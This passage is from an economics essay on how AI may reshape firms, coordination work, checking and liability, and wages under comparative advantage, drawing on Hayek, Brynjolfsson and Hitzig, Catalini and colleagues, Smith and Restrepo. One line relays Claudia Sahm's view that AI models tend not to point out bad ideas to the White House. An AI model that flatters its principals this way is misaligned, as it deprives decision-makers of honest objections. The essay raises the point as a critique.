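- *v*/6 + *αv*/2 if the managers own them.

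(Both cases also include the same term for all three working together.) The first reward is larger if *λ* > 1 + 3*α*. Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest if it owns the cafés, so central ownership is then better overall. If a manager alone could achieve a fifth of *v*, joint direction would have to make effort more than 60 per cent more valuable.

Hayek's case arises when only the manager can hold the local knowledge. The second café's ovens are useless to headquarters without the second manager's knowledge, so headquarters gains nothing by owning both sets. *λ* is then effectively 1, which can't exceed 1 + 3*α*, so the managers should own the cafés. If AI turns the knowledge into something headquarters can buy and store, joint direction brings gains again, and central ownership can be the better arrangement.

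The other obstacle is attention. With *N* cafés, of which headquarters can follow only *K*, the condition becomes

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

For 100 cafés and the same *α* of a fifth, joint direction needs to make effort about six times as valuable if headquarters can follow only 20 cafés, but only 1.2 times as valuable if it can follow all 100. So processing capacity can matter a great deal even if all the knowledge is already in a database.

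Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Their best evidence comes from retail. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to decide when each shop should mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and by 1991 its software was generating each store's restocking orders. The market share of the four largest American retailers has risen from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent today.

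These trends fit the predictions, but they mostly predate modern AI, and concentration can rise for other reasons, such as lax merger policy. More important for workers, the chapter cites a finding that firms that invest heavily in information technology grow mainly in sales rather than headcount. If AI continues that pattern, a more centralised economy could have much bigger firms without many more employees.

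The model does not include unemployment, so the café managers keep working whoever owns the ovens. Under central ownership, however, they lose the option of running the café without headquarters, which weakens their bargaining position when the parties divide the proceeds. They might still earn more in total if joint direction makes the business much more valuable.

### Two replies

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that much tacit knowledge is held at headquarters. A café chain's head office has expertise in marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual already covers much of what the local manager does. AI could therefore give a lone café owner the forecasting and stock control that only a chain can afford today. Goldfarb also expects the technology to spread widely, as personal computers and the internet did, and cites an experiment in which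 individuals using AI performed as well as teams without it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI can favour decentralisation if headquarters' knowledge becomes easy to transfer, but they still expect centralisation where decisions depend heavily on one another.

Both sides discuss the prediction by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI will make one-person billion-dollar companies possible. Such a company would employ only one person, whether it counts as centralisation, because one person would control so much, or as decentralisation, because one person could compete with a corporation.

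Followers of Hayek argue instead that even very good AI would not make central planning work. A café chain plans its own affairs, but it relies on prices set outside the firm when it buys flour and rents premises. A planner of the whole economy would have no such prices to rely on. Goldfarb also questions drawing conclusions about command economies from a model of one firm. Some of the knowledge a planner needs also doesn't exist until somebody tries something. Sales records can show how many people buy peppermint ice cream, but they are a much poorer guide to demand for a flavour nobody has sold. And if everybody has AI, the planner's computer has to predict an economy in which many other computers are about as capable as it is.

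This is a fairly convincing argument against planning a whole economy. A planner could experiment with new flavours, but would still have to work out what the ingredients were worth in every other use.

### Whether people do the coordinating

Whether an economy uses markets or planners is a separate question from whether people or software do the coordinating. So if planning fails, it doesn't follow that people will keep their coordinating jobs.

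| | People do the work | Software does the work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market | Two traders haggle over a cargo | Trading programs buy and sell shares from each other |
| Plan | Officials set a factory's targets | Walmart's system orders stock for a store |

Hayek's argument favours the top row over the bottom one, but it gives almost no reason to expect one column over another. In 1945 the "man on the spot" had to be a person, because nothing else there could notice a half-empty ship and make an offer for the space. A program with access to the port's data could now do both, and it would respond to prices just as Hayek described.

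Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss an economy in which many separate AI systems make all the decisions. There are good reasons to keep control local in such an economy, but none of them requires a local human. Signals take time to travel, so a trading program does better running next to the exchange, and a rover on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth. Contracts between machines would also have gaps, so somebody's machine would need the authority to act when something unforeseen happened.

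Software has done some of this work for decades, but only within narrow rules. A trading program, for example, doesn't call a supplier to ask why a delivery is late. AI agents, which can search, write messages and place orders on their own, could in principle do the rest. In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment, Anthropic let a language model make all the key decisions for a small shop. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the shop didn't make a profit and that the model made some comically bad choices. They also cite studies from the same year in which teams of AI agents often did no better than one good agent, and sometimes did worse. The models in those tests are now well out of date, so the failures are weak evidence about what agents can do today and even weaker evidence about what they will do under abundance.

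Deming offers a reason to expect people to stay in charge of strategy, at least. Suppose two rival chains ask the same AI where to open new shops. The right answer for each depends on what the other does. Forked Lightning argues that, since both have the same advice, the chain with the better human in charge will win. That could keep a few people very well paid, but the argument holds only while a person's judgement improves on the machine's. For some years, a strong chess player working with a program could beat the program alone, but the programs improved until the player had little to add. Deming also argues that language models are never fully up to date because they reason from training data, but this is much less convincing now that models can look things up.

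Rivalry could also keep increasing the total amount of coordinating work. If one side in a lawsuit hires more lawyers, the other side has to respond, and both may end up spending more with the same chance of winning. Antioch describes research that finds this pattern in advertising, lobbying and litigation. Unlike freight, this work has no obvious physical limit. It will employ more people only if hiring another person helps more than spending the same money on compute.

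AI agents may well start by taking over coordination that nobody is paid to do, such as comparing insurance policies or waiting on hold, so no one would lose a job. Paid intermediaries are more likely to lose work, because part of an estate agent's fee depends on house-hunting being inconvenient.

If coordination took less work, there would also be more of it. A household with a broken boiler might ring three plumbers for quotes today, but its software could ask fifty. If the plumbers' software writes the quotes, the 47 extra quotes take up nobody's time. The household still needs one plumber to fix the boiler.

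## Deciding what to produce and answering for the choice

Production is useful only if it serves people's purposes, which seems to guarantee people a role in any economy. A factory that can make anything still needs someone to decide what it should make, because the ability to make something doesn't determine whether it is worth making.

That may well be true, but people can direct production in four ways:

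- as consumers, by buying one thing rather than another;
- as owners, by investing in one project rather than another;
- as citizens, by voting on what the government should build or forbid;
- as employees, by exercising judgement for pay, as a shop's buyer or a planning officer does.

Only employees earn a wage for deciding what an economy produces. Consumers decide by spending money, owners earn a return on their capital, and voters are unpaid. So people could keep complete authority over production even if hardly anyone had a job making those decisions.

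### A town with automated factories

In an imaginary town of 10,000 adults, factories can make anything cheaply, but only when somebody tells them what to make. Each adult spends two hours a week choosing what to order. Together they spend 20,000 unpaid hours a week, equal to 500 full-time jobs. The factories' owners meet to decide whether to expand, and twice a year the residents vote on public projects, such as building a swimming pool or a clinic. The town also employs 20 people, including a mayor, a safety inspector and designers who work out what the voters meant by "a nicer high street".

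A town of 10,000 might be run by people and still employ only 20 of them, or 0.2 per cent, to run it. The figure of 20 is invented, but there is reason to expect a small number. Choosing a design for a washing machine takes the same effort whether the factory makes a hundred or a million. Unlike installation, that work doesn't grow with the number of machines. Greater variety takes more choosing, but a household that orders a sofa to its own design does that work itself.

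Actual governments also employ few people to make the final choices. The United States has roughly half a million elected officials, including members of school boards and town councils. That is about 0.3 per cent of the number of payroll jobs, and many of the posts are part-time or unpaid.

Busy residents could hire people to choose for them, as some households hire interior designers. Designers would have to be better or cheaper than software that does the same job. Hayek's point about local knowledge applies here, since residents know their own tastes better than any planner, but they can describe those tastes to a machine as easily as to a designer.

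(Residents with no money can't decide anything as consumers, and those with no shares can't decide anything as owners. If wages disappeared, the vote might be the only one of these powers that many people had left.)

### The Council of Economic Advisers

The White House Council of Economic Advisers employs about 35 people to use their judgement in advising the American president. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, ran it from 2013 to early 2017. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what those 35 did.

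The ten would brief the president, testify to Congress, sit in meetings and argue with outside economists, while AI did most of the analysis and drafting. Furman had also been a junior member of the council's staff in the 1990s, and he thinks AI directed by senior people could do 95 per cent of that job. The other 5 per cent included errands, such as finding Joseph Stiglitz a new tie after he spilled something on his.

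Furman thinks the jobs of junior staff at the National Economic Council, a neighbouring White House office, are probably safer than those of more senior staff at the Council of Economic Advisers, because the junior staff spend much of their time running meetings and building coalitions.

The estimate covers only the work the council used to do. Furman treats what the council should do next as a separate and more important question. Somebody has to decide that, but the work they choose could take ten people or fifty. If ten people can do the old work, the council would have to do three and a half times as much work to keep all 35 employed.

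Irwin (2026), in *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance*, quotes Casey Mulligan, chief economist at the Department of Health and Human Services, who built AI tools at two federal offices. The tools made research better and faster, so people wanted more of it, and the offices ended up needing more economists. This scale effect creates jobs only while each extra study still needs an economist. At the White House, the president's limited time for reading memos may also limit demand for research.

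Claudia Sahm, who used to work for Furman, argues that the council's most important job is to stop bad ideas. 凤凰网's *“用AI换掉20个经济学家”引论战* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, relays her favourite example, a memo that Kenneth Arrow, a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote while on the council's staff in the 1960s to oppose a plan to widen the Panama Canal with atomic bombs. Arrow often said that the memo was the most valuable thing he ever did. Sahm says AI models tend not to point out bad ideas, whereas economists on leave from a university can say no to the White House without losing much.

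That is a good reason to keep some independent people involved. But it took only one economist to write the memo, and future models may not share this tendency.

### Checking the machines' work

Someone would also have to check the memos that AI writes. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model the whole economy around this problem. Machines can produce more as compute grows, but people don't gain more time to check the output. Checking therefore becomes the scarce input, and people who can do it well are paid for it.

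The model compares two costs for each task. The cost of automating it is

*c*ₐ = *H*/(*K* × *D*),

where *H* measures how complicated the task is, *K* is compute and *D* is the stock of public and private knowledge the machine can draw on. The cost of checking the result is

*c*ᵥ = *w* × *t*/*S*,

where *w* is the checker's wage, *t* is how long a mistake takes to come to light and *S* is the checker's experience. A programmer may learn of a mistake within milliseconds, while a venture capitalist may wait years. The wait counts as a cost because whoever approved the work remains responsible for it in the meantime. Experience reduces the cost because an expert can often see what will go wrong without waiting for it to happen.

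Suppose an engineer who charges $100 an hour needs ten hours of testing to find a mistake in a structural design. The check costs $1,000. An engineer with four times the experience needs only two and a half hours, but if such engineers are rare enough to charge $600 an hour, the check costs $1,500. Checking can therefore get more expensive in difficult fields even as the checkers get better at it.

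A firm automates a task if a machine is cheaper than a worker, and pays to check the work if the check is worth more than it costs. These two decisions give four cases, since either a machine or a worker can do the task, with or without a check.

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap to automate | Machines do it and people check it | Machines do it and nobody checks it |
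| Expensive to automate | People do it and others can check it | People do it and others have to trust them |

Catalini and colleagues call the top right-hand case the "Runaway Risk Zone" and expect it to grow, because compute keeps lowering the cost of automation while checking stays expensive. This growth would be bad for people hoping to make a living from checking, because firms facing a shortage of checkers can leave the work unchecked instead of hiring them.

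### Liability

Strict liability laws create jobs for checkers, because the value of a check to a firm depends largely on how much the firm pays when something goes wrong. Suppose one AI-written design in a thousand has a dangerous fault, each fault does $10 million of damage, and a check that costs $1,000 finds every fault. The expected damage from an unchecked design is $10,000. A firm that is liable for all of it will pay for the check. A firm that is liable for only 5 per cent expects to pay $500, so it will skip the check.

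Better AI removes these checking jobs again. If only one design in 100,000 is faulty, the expected damage per design is $100, and even a fully liable firm won't spend $1,000 to avoid it. In the formal model, firms likewise spend less on checking as AI becomes better aligned with what people intend, and more as they deploy more of it. So the number of checkers depends on whether output grows faster than the fault rate falls. If output grows tenfold while the fault rate falls a hundredfold, total expected damage drops by 90 per cent.

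Even when more output justifies more checking, firms may only need to check a sample. An inspector who examines 3,000 randomly chosen products and finds no faults can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one in a thousand is faulty. This holds whether the factory made a hundred thousand products or a hundred million. At an hour each, the inspections would take two full-time inspectors less than a year. Sampling is no use for bridges, where a single missed fault can kill people, or for faults that take years to appear. But for many ordinary goods, a factory could increase its output enormously without hiring another inspector.

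Somebody must also pay for the mistakes that get through. In MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), Catalini predicts that people will be valued for "our ability to steer and stand behind what is created". But standing behind something often takes money more than labour, since a company can be liable and an insurer can cover the loss. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to sell guaranteed results, and think the business may concentrate in a few underwriters big enough to absorb the losses. Much of the reward for bearing risk would then go to the owners of those underwriters.

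An insurance fund can't go to prison or lose a medical licence, so there is still a case for having a named person who can, though one doctor could sign thousands of diagnoses.

### How long people would be the checkers

Catalini and colleagues argue that using one AI to check another's work, the obvious way to save money on checking, breeds false confidence because similar models tend to make similar mistakes. Suppose a batch contains ten faulty designs. A checker that independently catches 90 per cent of faults would leave one, but a checker that shares the blind spots behind eight of them would leave at least eight, and its owners may believe that only one remains.

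This is a serious problem and a reason to use checkers that are unlike the designer, but they need not be people. They could be a different kind of program, or a machine that loads a model of the bridge until it breaks. The paper also counts checking as machine work once somebody finds a way to measure it, for instance with an automated test. The checking that remains is then human partly by definition, and we can't infer from that how much of it there will be.

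The model's prediction about pay also needs care because it follows from the choice of formula. The model combines human checking and steering with measurable work in a Cobb–Douglas function, which, as in Bara's model, fixes the share of income that checking and steering earn. If capital earned 30 per cent of income and checking and steering earned half of the rest, their share would stay at 35 per cent however much the machines produced. The formula also doesn't determine how many people share that money, since someone with a hundred times a beginner's experience supplies as much checking as a hundred beginners.

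Catalini and colleagues use their model to argue, against Restrepo, that human work would be missed, because unchecked machines would use up real resources on work that only looked useful. But Restrepo assumes that machines will eventually do every bottleneck task, and that would include checking. The disagreement is therefore about whether machines will ever check well enough, and on this Catalini and colleagues are much less reassuring than in their reply to Restrepo. They call people's advantage in unprecedented situations "strictly provisional", since AI that can simulate the world might acquire it. They expect the value of checking to go to "a progressively narrower set of global super-experts".

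Experts may speed up their own replacement by correcting machines, because their corrections become training data that helps later machines work without them. An expert who refuses to help loses the fee, and rivals' corrections train the machines anyway.

Experts are also hard to replace once machines do the junior work through which people used to gain experience. Sahm raised this about Furman's proposal, and Irwin notes that senior people in consulting and investment banking worry about it too. Training could itself provide some jobs. Suppose a profession needs 1,000 senior checkers who each work for 25 years, so it must replace 40 a year. If training takes five years and half the trainees succeed, it needs 400 trainees at any time. But if better AI halves the number of senior checkers needed, the profession needs only 200 trainees. Catalini and colleagues expect much of the training to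 move into simulations, where trainees may have to pay instead of earning a wage.

### Decisions that a person ought to make

The argument from checking depends on people doing something better than machines. Susskind's "moral limits" to automation are supposed to hold even if people have no such advantage, on the grounds that a person ought to make certain decisions, such as sentencing a criminal, firing a weapon or ending a patient's treatment. This goes further than preferring a person, as someone might prefer a human barista, because an automated sentence could wrong a defendant even if nobody in the courtroom minded.

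Susskind collects several reasons for thinking so. Some philosophers hold that only rational beings like us can make moral judgements, and that a machine could at best imitate such judgements. Others say that only a person can be held responsible. John Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, sees a kind of solidarity in being judged by someone who shares our rational nature. If AI became fully general, there would also be the larger task of giving it the right values, which most people working on the problem assume humans should do.

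Whether such a limit lasts depends on whether the reason for it has to do with results. Suppose human judges reach the wrong verdict in 10 cases out of 1,000.

Suppose human judges make ten mistakes per 1,000 cases. Someone who wants human judges because they make the fewest mistakes should switch to a machine that makes nine. Someone who values a human hearing enough to accept five extra mistakes should switch once a machine makes fewer than five. In both cases, the limit on replacing human judges disappears once machines are accurate enough, though nobody may know in advance when that will happen.

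A third person wants human judges however many extra mistakes they make. Better machines can't refute that position, because it doesn't depend on machines being worse. But if the machine makes one mistake per 1,000 verdicts, keeping human judges means nine more wrong verdicts, and some of those will send innocent people to prison. The position isn't absurd, since many people would object to a trial at which the defendant could not speak, even if speaking never changed a verdict. Still, Susskind expects very capable machines to test the intuitions even of people who hold it.

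Some reasons for having a human decide sound purely moral but depend on results. One reason people give is that a human can explain the decision. But doctors often fall back on instinct when pressed to explain a diagnosis, and a machine might one day give better explanations.

Even if some work morally ought to be done by people, that would preserve many jobs only where the work requires a person's continuing presence. The United States has roughly 30,000 state judges, and ten times as many would still hold only about 0.2 per cent of the country's payroll jobs. A belief that every child ought to have a human teacher would protect more jobs, because a teacher can look after only so many children. It would preserve more than three million American jobs in public schools alone, but these are only about 2 per cent of the total, far short of full employment.

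The person who decides doesn't always have to be paid a wage, either. In England and Wales, volunteer magistrates deal with more than nine in ten criminal cases. American federal courts pay jurors only $50 a day. A society that believed people should make moral decisions might treat making them as a duty of citizenship.

### Laws that require a person

Legislators can require a human decision-maker without settling these philosophical questions. The European Union's Platform Work Directive covers companies that organise work through apps, such as ride-hailing and food delivery firms. According to the law firm Ogletree, it requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The text on EUR-Lex gives workers hired through an intermediary the same protection. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to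 Lexis+.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older and broader rule, gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that seriously affect them, such as the refusal of a loan. The European Commission has proposed loosening it. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group that opposes the change, says it would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. Under the proposal, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

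Jobs that exist because the law requires them last only as long as legislators keep the requirement, and rules on AI can change quickly. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Council of the European Union adopted a regulation on 29 June 2026 to simplify how the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, is implemented. The Act had been in force for less than two years.

These jobs may also be few. A delivery company with a million couriers might consider suspending 50,000 of them in a year. If staff spend half an hour on each case, the reviews take 25,000 hours, or about 14 full-time jobs. If they glance at the software's recommendation for one minute and click "approve", the reviews take about 830 hours, less than half a job. In both cases, the company could say that a person had decided. EDRi fears something like the one-minute version, in which human involvement becomes "a formal rather than meaningful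 safeguard".

A stricter law could create more jobs by requiring an hour's review by two people, but so could a law requiring an attendant in every lift. The number of jobs would then depend on how much extra the public was willing to pay to keep people employed, whether or not the work involved any judgement.

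## What people are paid when machines can do every task

Some transport, coordination and checking may stay human for years because machines do it badly. Even if machines did all of this, and everything else, better than any person, people could still have paid work because of comparative advantage. Economists have taught this principle since David Ricardo wrote about trade between England and Portugal in 1817. It is sound, but it guarantees much less about pay than about jobs.

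### The doctor and the gigaflop

Ricardo's reason is comparative advantage, which depends on opportunity cost. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, by the economics writer Noah Smith (2024), makes the best-known case that comparative advantage would protect workers from AI. It addresses technologists who expect their inventions to put everybody out of work. In one example, a venture capitalist types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because typing would take time away from deals. The secretary keeps the job because the venture capitalist's time is limited. AI has a similar limit, because the world has only so much compute at any moment.

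Smith imagines that one gigaflop of compute (a small unit of computing capacity) can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor in a one-hour appointment, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 of value in the same hour. The AI produces five times as much value as the human doctor, but using it for the appointment means giving up $2,000 of engineering to get $1,000 of medical care. The human gives up far less by seeing the patient, so it makes sense to leave the appointment to the human and use the gigaflop for engineering.

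That determines who does the work, but not what the doctor earns. If a gigaflop gives patients $1,000 of value and the human gives them $200, a fifth of a gigaflop can replace the human's hour. Nobody who cares only about the treatment will pay the doctor more than that fifth costs:

doctor's hourly pay ≤ 1/5 × price of a gigaflop.

When a gigaflop costs $2,000, the ceiling on the doctor's fee is $400, which has no effect because the appointment is worth only $200 to the patient. If the price of a gigaflop falls to $500, the ceiling falls to $100. A doctor who asks for more then loses the patient to a machine, even though the doctor and the AI are both as good as before.

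Smith expects AI to make people rich enough to pay very well for human work. If income per head reached $10 million, people might readily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. But they wouldn't have to if a fifth of a gigaflop could do the same job for $400. Greater wealth could then raise the doctor's fee to at most $400, unless patients wanted a human doctor for its own sake.

### Whether compute or uses for it run out first

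Many of Smith's readers replied that compute would become too cheap for this to matter. Smith's 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* keeps his original answer that more AI makes society richer, a richer society wants more AI, and so the opportunity cost of AI rises "without limit".

Compute can be cheaper in a richer economy, because its price depends on the value of the last gigaflop's use, and that value can fall as the economy grows. Suppose the world has uses for 1,000 gigaflops that are worth at least $1,000 each, including medical appointments, and that any further uses are worth only $500. With 900 gigaflops, the price is at least $1,000 and the ceiling on a doctor's pay is at least $200. With 1,100, the last hundred go to the $500 uses, so the price is $500 and the ceiling is $100. The second economy does everything the first one does and more, yet its doctors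 may earn half as much.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) models both possibilities. People and AI work on projects, each involving a problem that the worker may not know enough to solve. For example, an economy might have 100 people who can each solve 50 per cent of problems, an AI that can solve 80 per cent, and enough compute for 600 projects.

If there are 1,000 projects worth trying, there isn't enough compute for all of them. AI alone would leave 400 untried, so even a person who is worse than the AI adds something. Everybody has a job, and a unit of compute costs what it can produce alone, which is 0.8 of a project. If there are only 500 projects, AI can take on all of them with compute to spare, so compute is free. Giving a project to a person instead would save nothing and cut its chance of success from 80 per cent to 50. Everyone who knows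 less than the AI is therefore unemployed, and some of the gains go to whoever owns the projects.

So comparative advantage protects jobs only while a shortage of compute leaves useful work undone. Whether it would leave any undone depends on how much people want, which is a separate question.

Ide and Talamàs also consider an AI that lacks one ability every project needs. Compute is again free, but now everyone has work and all the gains go to labour, because no project can go ahead without a person. Free compute can therefore be the best or the worst outcome for workers, depending on whether AI has that ability. In the 2025 version of *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, AI that can only give advice mainly benefits the least knowledgeable people, while AI that can work on its own mainly benefits the most knowledgeable.

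### Restrepo's model

Restrepo reaches a conclusion between Smith's ever-rising price and free compute. The model has two premises. First, the economy develops AGI, so each task takes a finite amount of compute, which eventually settles at some level above zero. Second, compute is finite at any moment but grows without limit. (Bara describes the model as one in which every task costs the same to automate. In fact the cost can differ from task to task, and those differences turn out to matter for wages.)

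Restrepo's examples of likely bottleneck work include logistics, decision making, feeding people, producing energy and advancing science. The examples of supplementary work include crafts, literature, hospitality and judging court cases. Restrepo suspects that academic economics is supplementary too.

A small invented economy shows how the model works. It needs two kinds of work, planning and delivery, and its output is

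output = 2 × √(planning × delivery).

In this example, 100 workers can each do one unit of planning or delivery. Before AGI, 50 plan and 50 deliver. Output is 100, and each worker earns 1.

Now machines learn to do both planning and delivery. A unit of planning takes them one unit of compute, and a unit of delivery takes four. All the workers move to delivery, because a person frees four units of compute there and only one in planning. This is the comparative advantage that Smith describes.

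It might seem that the machines should do all the planning and leave delivery to people for good. That works at first. But as compute grows, planning expands and delivery stays at 100, so another unit of delivery becomes more and more valuable while another unit of planning becomes less so. Once there are more than 400 units of compute, it pays to take four of them out of planning and use them to deliver. The same happens with any bottleneck. Either the economy needs ever more of it, which a fixed number of people can't supply, or its value rises until using compute for it is worthwhile. (Ricardo's theory allows this. When a very large country trades with a small one, the large country may produce both goods.)

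People don't have to stop delivering when machines start. But machines can now supply more of everything, so a worker is worth only the compute that he or she saves:

wage = *A* × *α*,

where *A* is the price of a unit of compute, measured in output, and *α* is the compute needed to replace the worker at whichever of his or her tasks takes the most. In the example *A* settles at 0.5 and *α* is 4, so each worker earns 2.

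| Compute | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before AGI) | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 400 | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| 4,000 | 2,200 | 200 | 9% |
| 40,000 | 20,200 | 200 | 1% |

Wages double and then stop rising. Output keeps growing with compute, so labour's share of income falls towards zero and nearly all income goes to the owners of the compute.

Better software doesn't necessarily lower these wages. If it halves the compute needed for both tasks, each worker saves half as much compute, but each unit of compute produces twice as much, so the wage is still 2. A worker's pay falls when AI gets better at that worker's task faster than at others. In Smith's example, AI that became ten times more efficient at medicine alone would cut the ceiling on the doctor's pay from $400 to $40.

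The cost of compute also limits pay for supplementary work. Machines may never take over some of this work, so a potter might keep making pots by hand for ever. But if the potter's pay rose above the cost of the compute that could replace the work, automating it would become worthwhile. In Restrepo's explanation, people keep such work because so many are available to do it that their wages are too low to make automating it worth the compute.

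### The no-AGI zone

Restrepo also shows that total wages can't end up below their level before AGI. To prove this, Restrepo imagines sending a small group of workers to a "no-AGI zone", where they produce everything as people did before.

In the example, ten of the 100 workers go. Five plan and five deliver, and together they produce 10, a tenth of what the whole economy used to produce. The rest of the economy loses the work they were doing, which is worth their current wages. If those wages came to less than 10, sending them away would increase total output. But in a competitive economy resources already go where they produce most, so no such rearrangement can raise output. The ten workers must therefore be earning at least 10 between them. (They actually earn 20, so the zone would be a bad idea.)

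The result applies to workers as a whole, so some could still lose. If 50 of the workers could only plan and the other 50 could only deliver, planners would earn 0.5 each and deliverers 2. Total wages would rise from 100 to 125, but each planner's pay would fall from 1 to 0.5.

In the proof, "before AGI" means an economy with no compute at all. In *Discussion*, their published response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefits to workers "much less assured" if the starting point is today's partly automated economy. They cite evidence that wages fall when machines take over the most expert parts of a job.

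The invented economy shows how large the difference can be. Suppose it has 4,000 units of compute, but machines can only plan. Each of the 100 deliverers works with an enormous amount of planning and earns about 6.3. When machines learn to deliver too, output rises from about 1,265 to 2,200, but the wage falls to 2. Consistent with the proof, that is still twice what workers earned before computers, but it is less than a third of what they earned when machines could only plan.

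Restrepo expects sudden drops like this if compute is plentiful and AI's abilities limit automation. If compute is the limit instead, machines take over each worker's tasks gradually, starting with those that need the least compute, and total wages rise throughout. Smith describes a similar drop in a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which people's work makes machines more valuable until machines can do the last task, and then people become a poor substitute for machines.

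### When people and machines need the same land

The proof assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce things in the economy. But the people in the no-AGI zone would also need land to live on and grow food, and they would have to outbid those who wanted it for machines.

A second invented economy has 100 workers, 100 acres and output equal to 2 × √(work × land). Machines that can do exactly what people do then add 9,900 units of work.

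| | Before the machines | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output | 200 | 2,000 |
| Pay per worker | 1 | 0.1 |
| Rent per acre | 1 | 10 |
| Total wages | 100 | 10 |
| Total rent | 100 | 1,000 |
| Income from compute | 0 | 990 |

Output rises tenfold and pay falls by 90 per cent. Ten workers who wanted to live the old way would need ten acres. They could still produce 20 on that land, but the rent is now 100, so they couldn't afford to rent it.

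If they owned the ten acres, they could carry on as before, or let the land for 100 and never work again. Restrepo notes in a footnote that, in general, wages and rents together rise even when wages fall. In this case, the total rises from 200 to 1,010. That is reassuring if everybody owns some land, but it doesn't help someone who owns nothing except the ability to work.

Restrepo's other reply is that AGI would also make more land and energy available, for example by finding better ways to use them. In the example, pay stays at 1 only if usable land grows a hundredfold, as fast as the total amount of work. Thompson and colleagues also note that Restrepo's results hold only if AI can replace materials, space and energy as well as labour. I find this easier to imagine for energy than for land in a city centre.

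### Horses, people and data centres

Horses have already faced this situation. They had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers still collapsed once engines could do the same work. Smith argues that horses and motor vehicles competed for the same scarce resources. Stables took up valuable city land and looking after horses took up people's time, and both the land and the time became more profitable to use for something else. Feed was not the problem, since it was getting cheaper.

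The cost of having a machine do the same work sets a ceiling on pay. A day of a horse's hauling, for example, was worth no more to its owner than the cost of doing it by lorry. Once that fell below the cost of the stable, feed and groom, keeping the horse made no sense. Cheap oats couldn't make up for expensive land. Cheap manufactured goods might likewise not save a worker if competition from data centres for land and electricity made rent and heating unaffordable.

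*AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* (Tabarrok 2025) more hopefully compares AI to the human competition that ordinary workers have faced over the past three centuries. Population growth and better transport exposed them to millions of people who were better than them at everything, and these workers' incomes rose. But those rivals needed food and housing too, and each took twenty years to raise, whereas a firm can copy an AI as soon as it has the chips. One reply to Tabarrok, which recommends Charles Dillon's *On comparative advantage and AGI*, objects that comparative advantage guarantees people work but not that the work will pay enough to eat. *Why I'm worried about job loss* similarly argues that the theory would still hold if people kept a few leftover tasks at a fraction of today's wages.

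A comment on *Four futures for cognitive labor* goes further and compares the owners of AI to the English landlords who enclosed common land. The commenter argues that, beyond a certain point, AI's owners would want people's land and have no use for their labour.

Unlike horses, people can protect themselves by owning land and shares, and by voting for governments that tax AI or limit the resources it uses. Smith thinks most governments would step in before people starved. But markets have sometimes left local people short of necessities. Smith notes that growing cash crops is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late nineteenth century.

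In the 2026 repost, Smith says many readers took the original argument as a promise of good jobs however capable AI became. Smith meant only that people would keep well-paid jobs if something limited the amount of AI without also limiting people, such as a shortage of compute or a law restricting the land and energy that data centres can use. Smith now favours some restriction of this kind.

The condition matters because a machine's hourly cost includes chip rent as well as electricity. Suppose a machine uses 10 cents of electricity, one kilowatt-hour, to replace an hour of human work. If chips are so scarce that renting them costs another $19.90, a worker can earn up to $20 an hour. If chips become plentiful and their rent falls to almost nothing, the most a worker can earn falls to about 10 cents an hour.

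If chips are nearly free and a machine uses one kilowatt-hour to do an hour of a person's work, a worker can earn at most enough in an eight-hour day to buy eight kilowatt-hours, whatever electricity costs. If growing their food and heating their home takes 20 kilowatt-hours a day, they can't live on that wage. The wage could cover those needs only if the machine used at least 2.5 kilowatt-hours per hour of work, or if chips stayed scarce.

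Smith's evidence that chips will stay scarce is Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. This is fairly weak, since a factory that costs twice as much may produce far more than twice the computing power. Thompson and colleagues offer better evidence, reporting that the quality-adjusted price of microprocessors fell by 48 per cent a year from 1994 to 2004 but by only 8 per cent a year from 2008 to 2013. Graphics chips, which run most AI, have kept improving for longer, although they face the same physical limits.

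Even so, if machines can do every task, they can also design chips and build chip factories. The main shortages would then be of materials, land and energy, which people need too. A legal limit on data centres therefore looks like a more dependable protection than a natural shortage of chips, if governments keep it.

### Jobs, pay and the labour share

Jobs could become scarce even if those that remain pay well. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, by Omer Edhan and Ziv Hellman, a job still needs a person as long as machines can't do at least one of its core tasks. If each job has five core tasks, drawn at random, and machines can do 99 per cent of all tasks, about 4.9 per cent of jobs still need a person. If machines can do 99.9 per cent of tasks, that share falls to about 0.5 per cent.

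The tasks left to humans have shrunk to a tenth, and the number of human jobs has fallen by roughly as much. If nothing else changes, total labour income also falls to a tenth, so income per remaining job stays about the same. Income per job could even rise if AI makes people much more productive at the tasks they keep.

That would be good news for anyone who kept a job, but it would be a misleading measure of how workers were doing. If one person fills each job, a few people earn as much as before and the rest earn nothing. If everybody keeps working, more and more people share each job, and pay per unit of labour falls towards zero. The random scattering may also overstate the number of jobs that need a person, because there would be fewer if the hardest tasks were concentrated in a few occupations.

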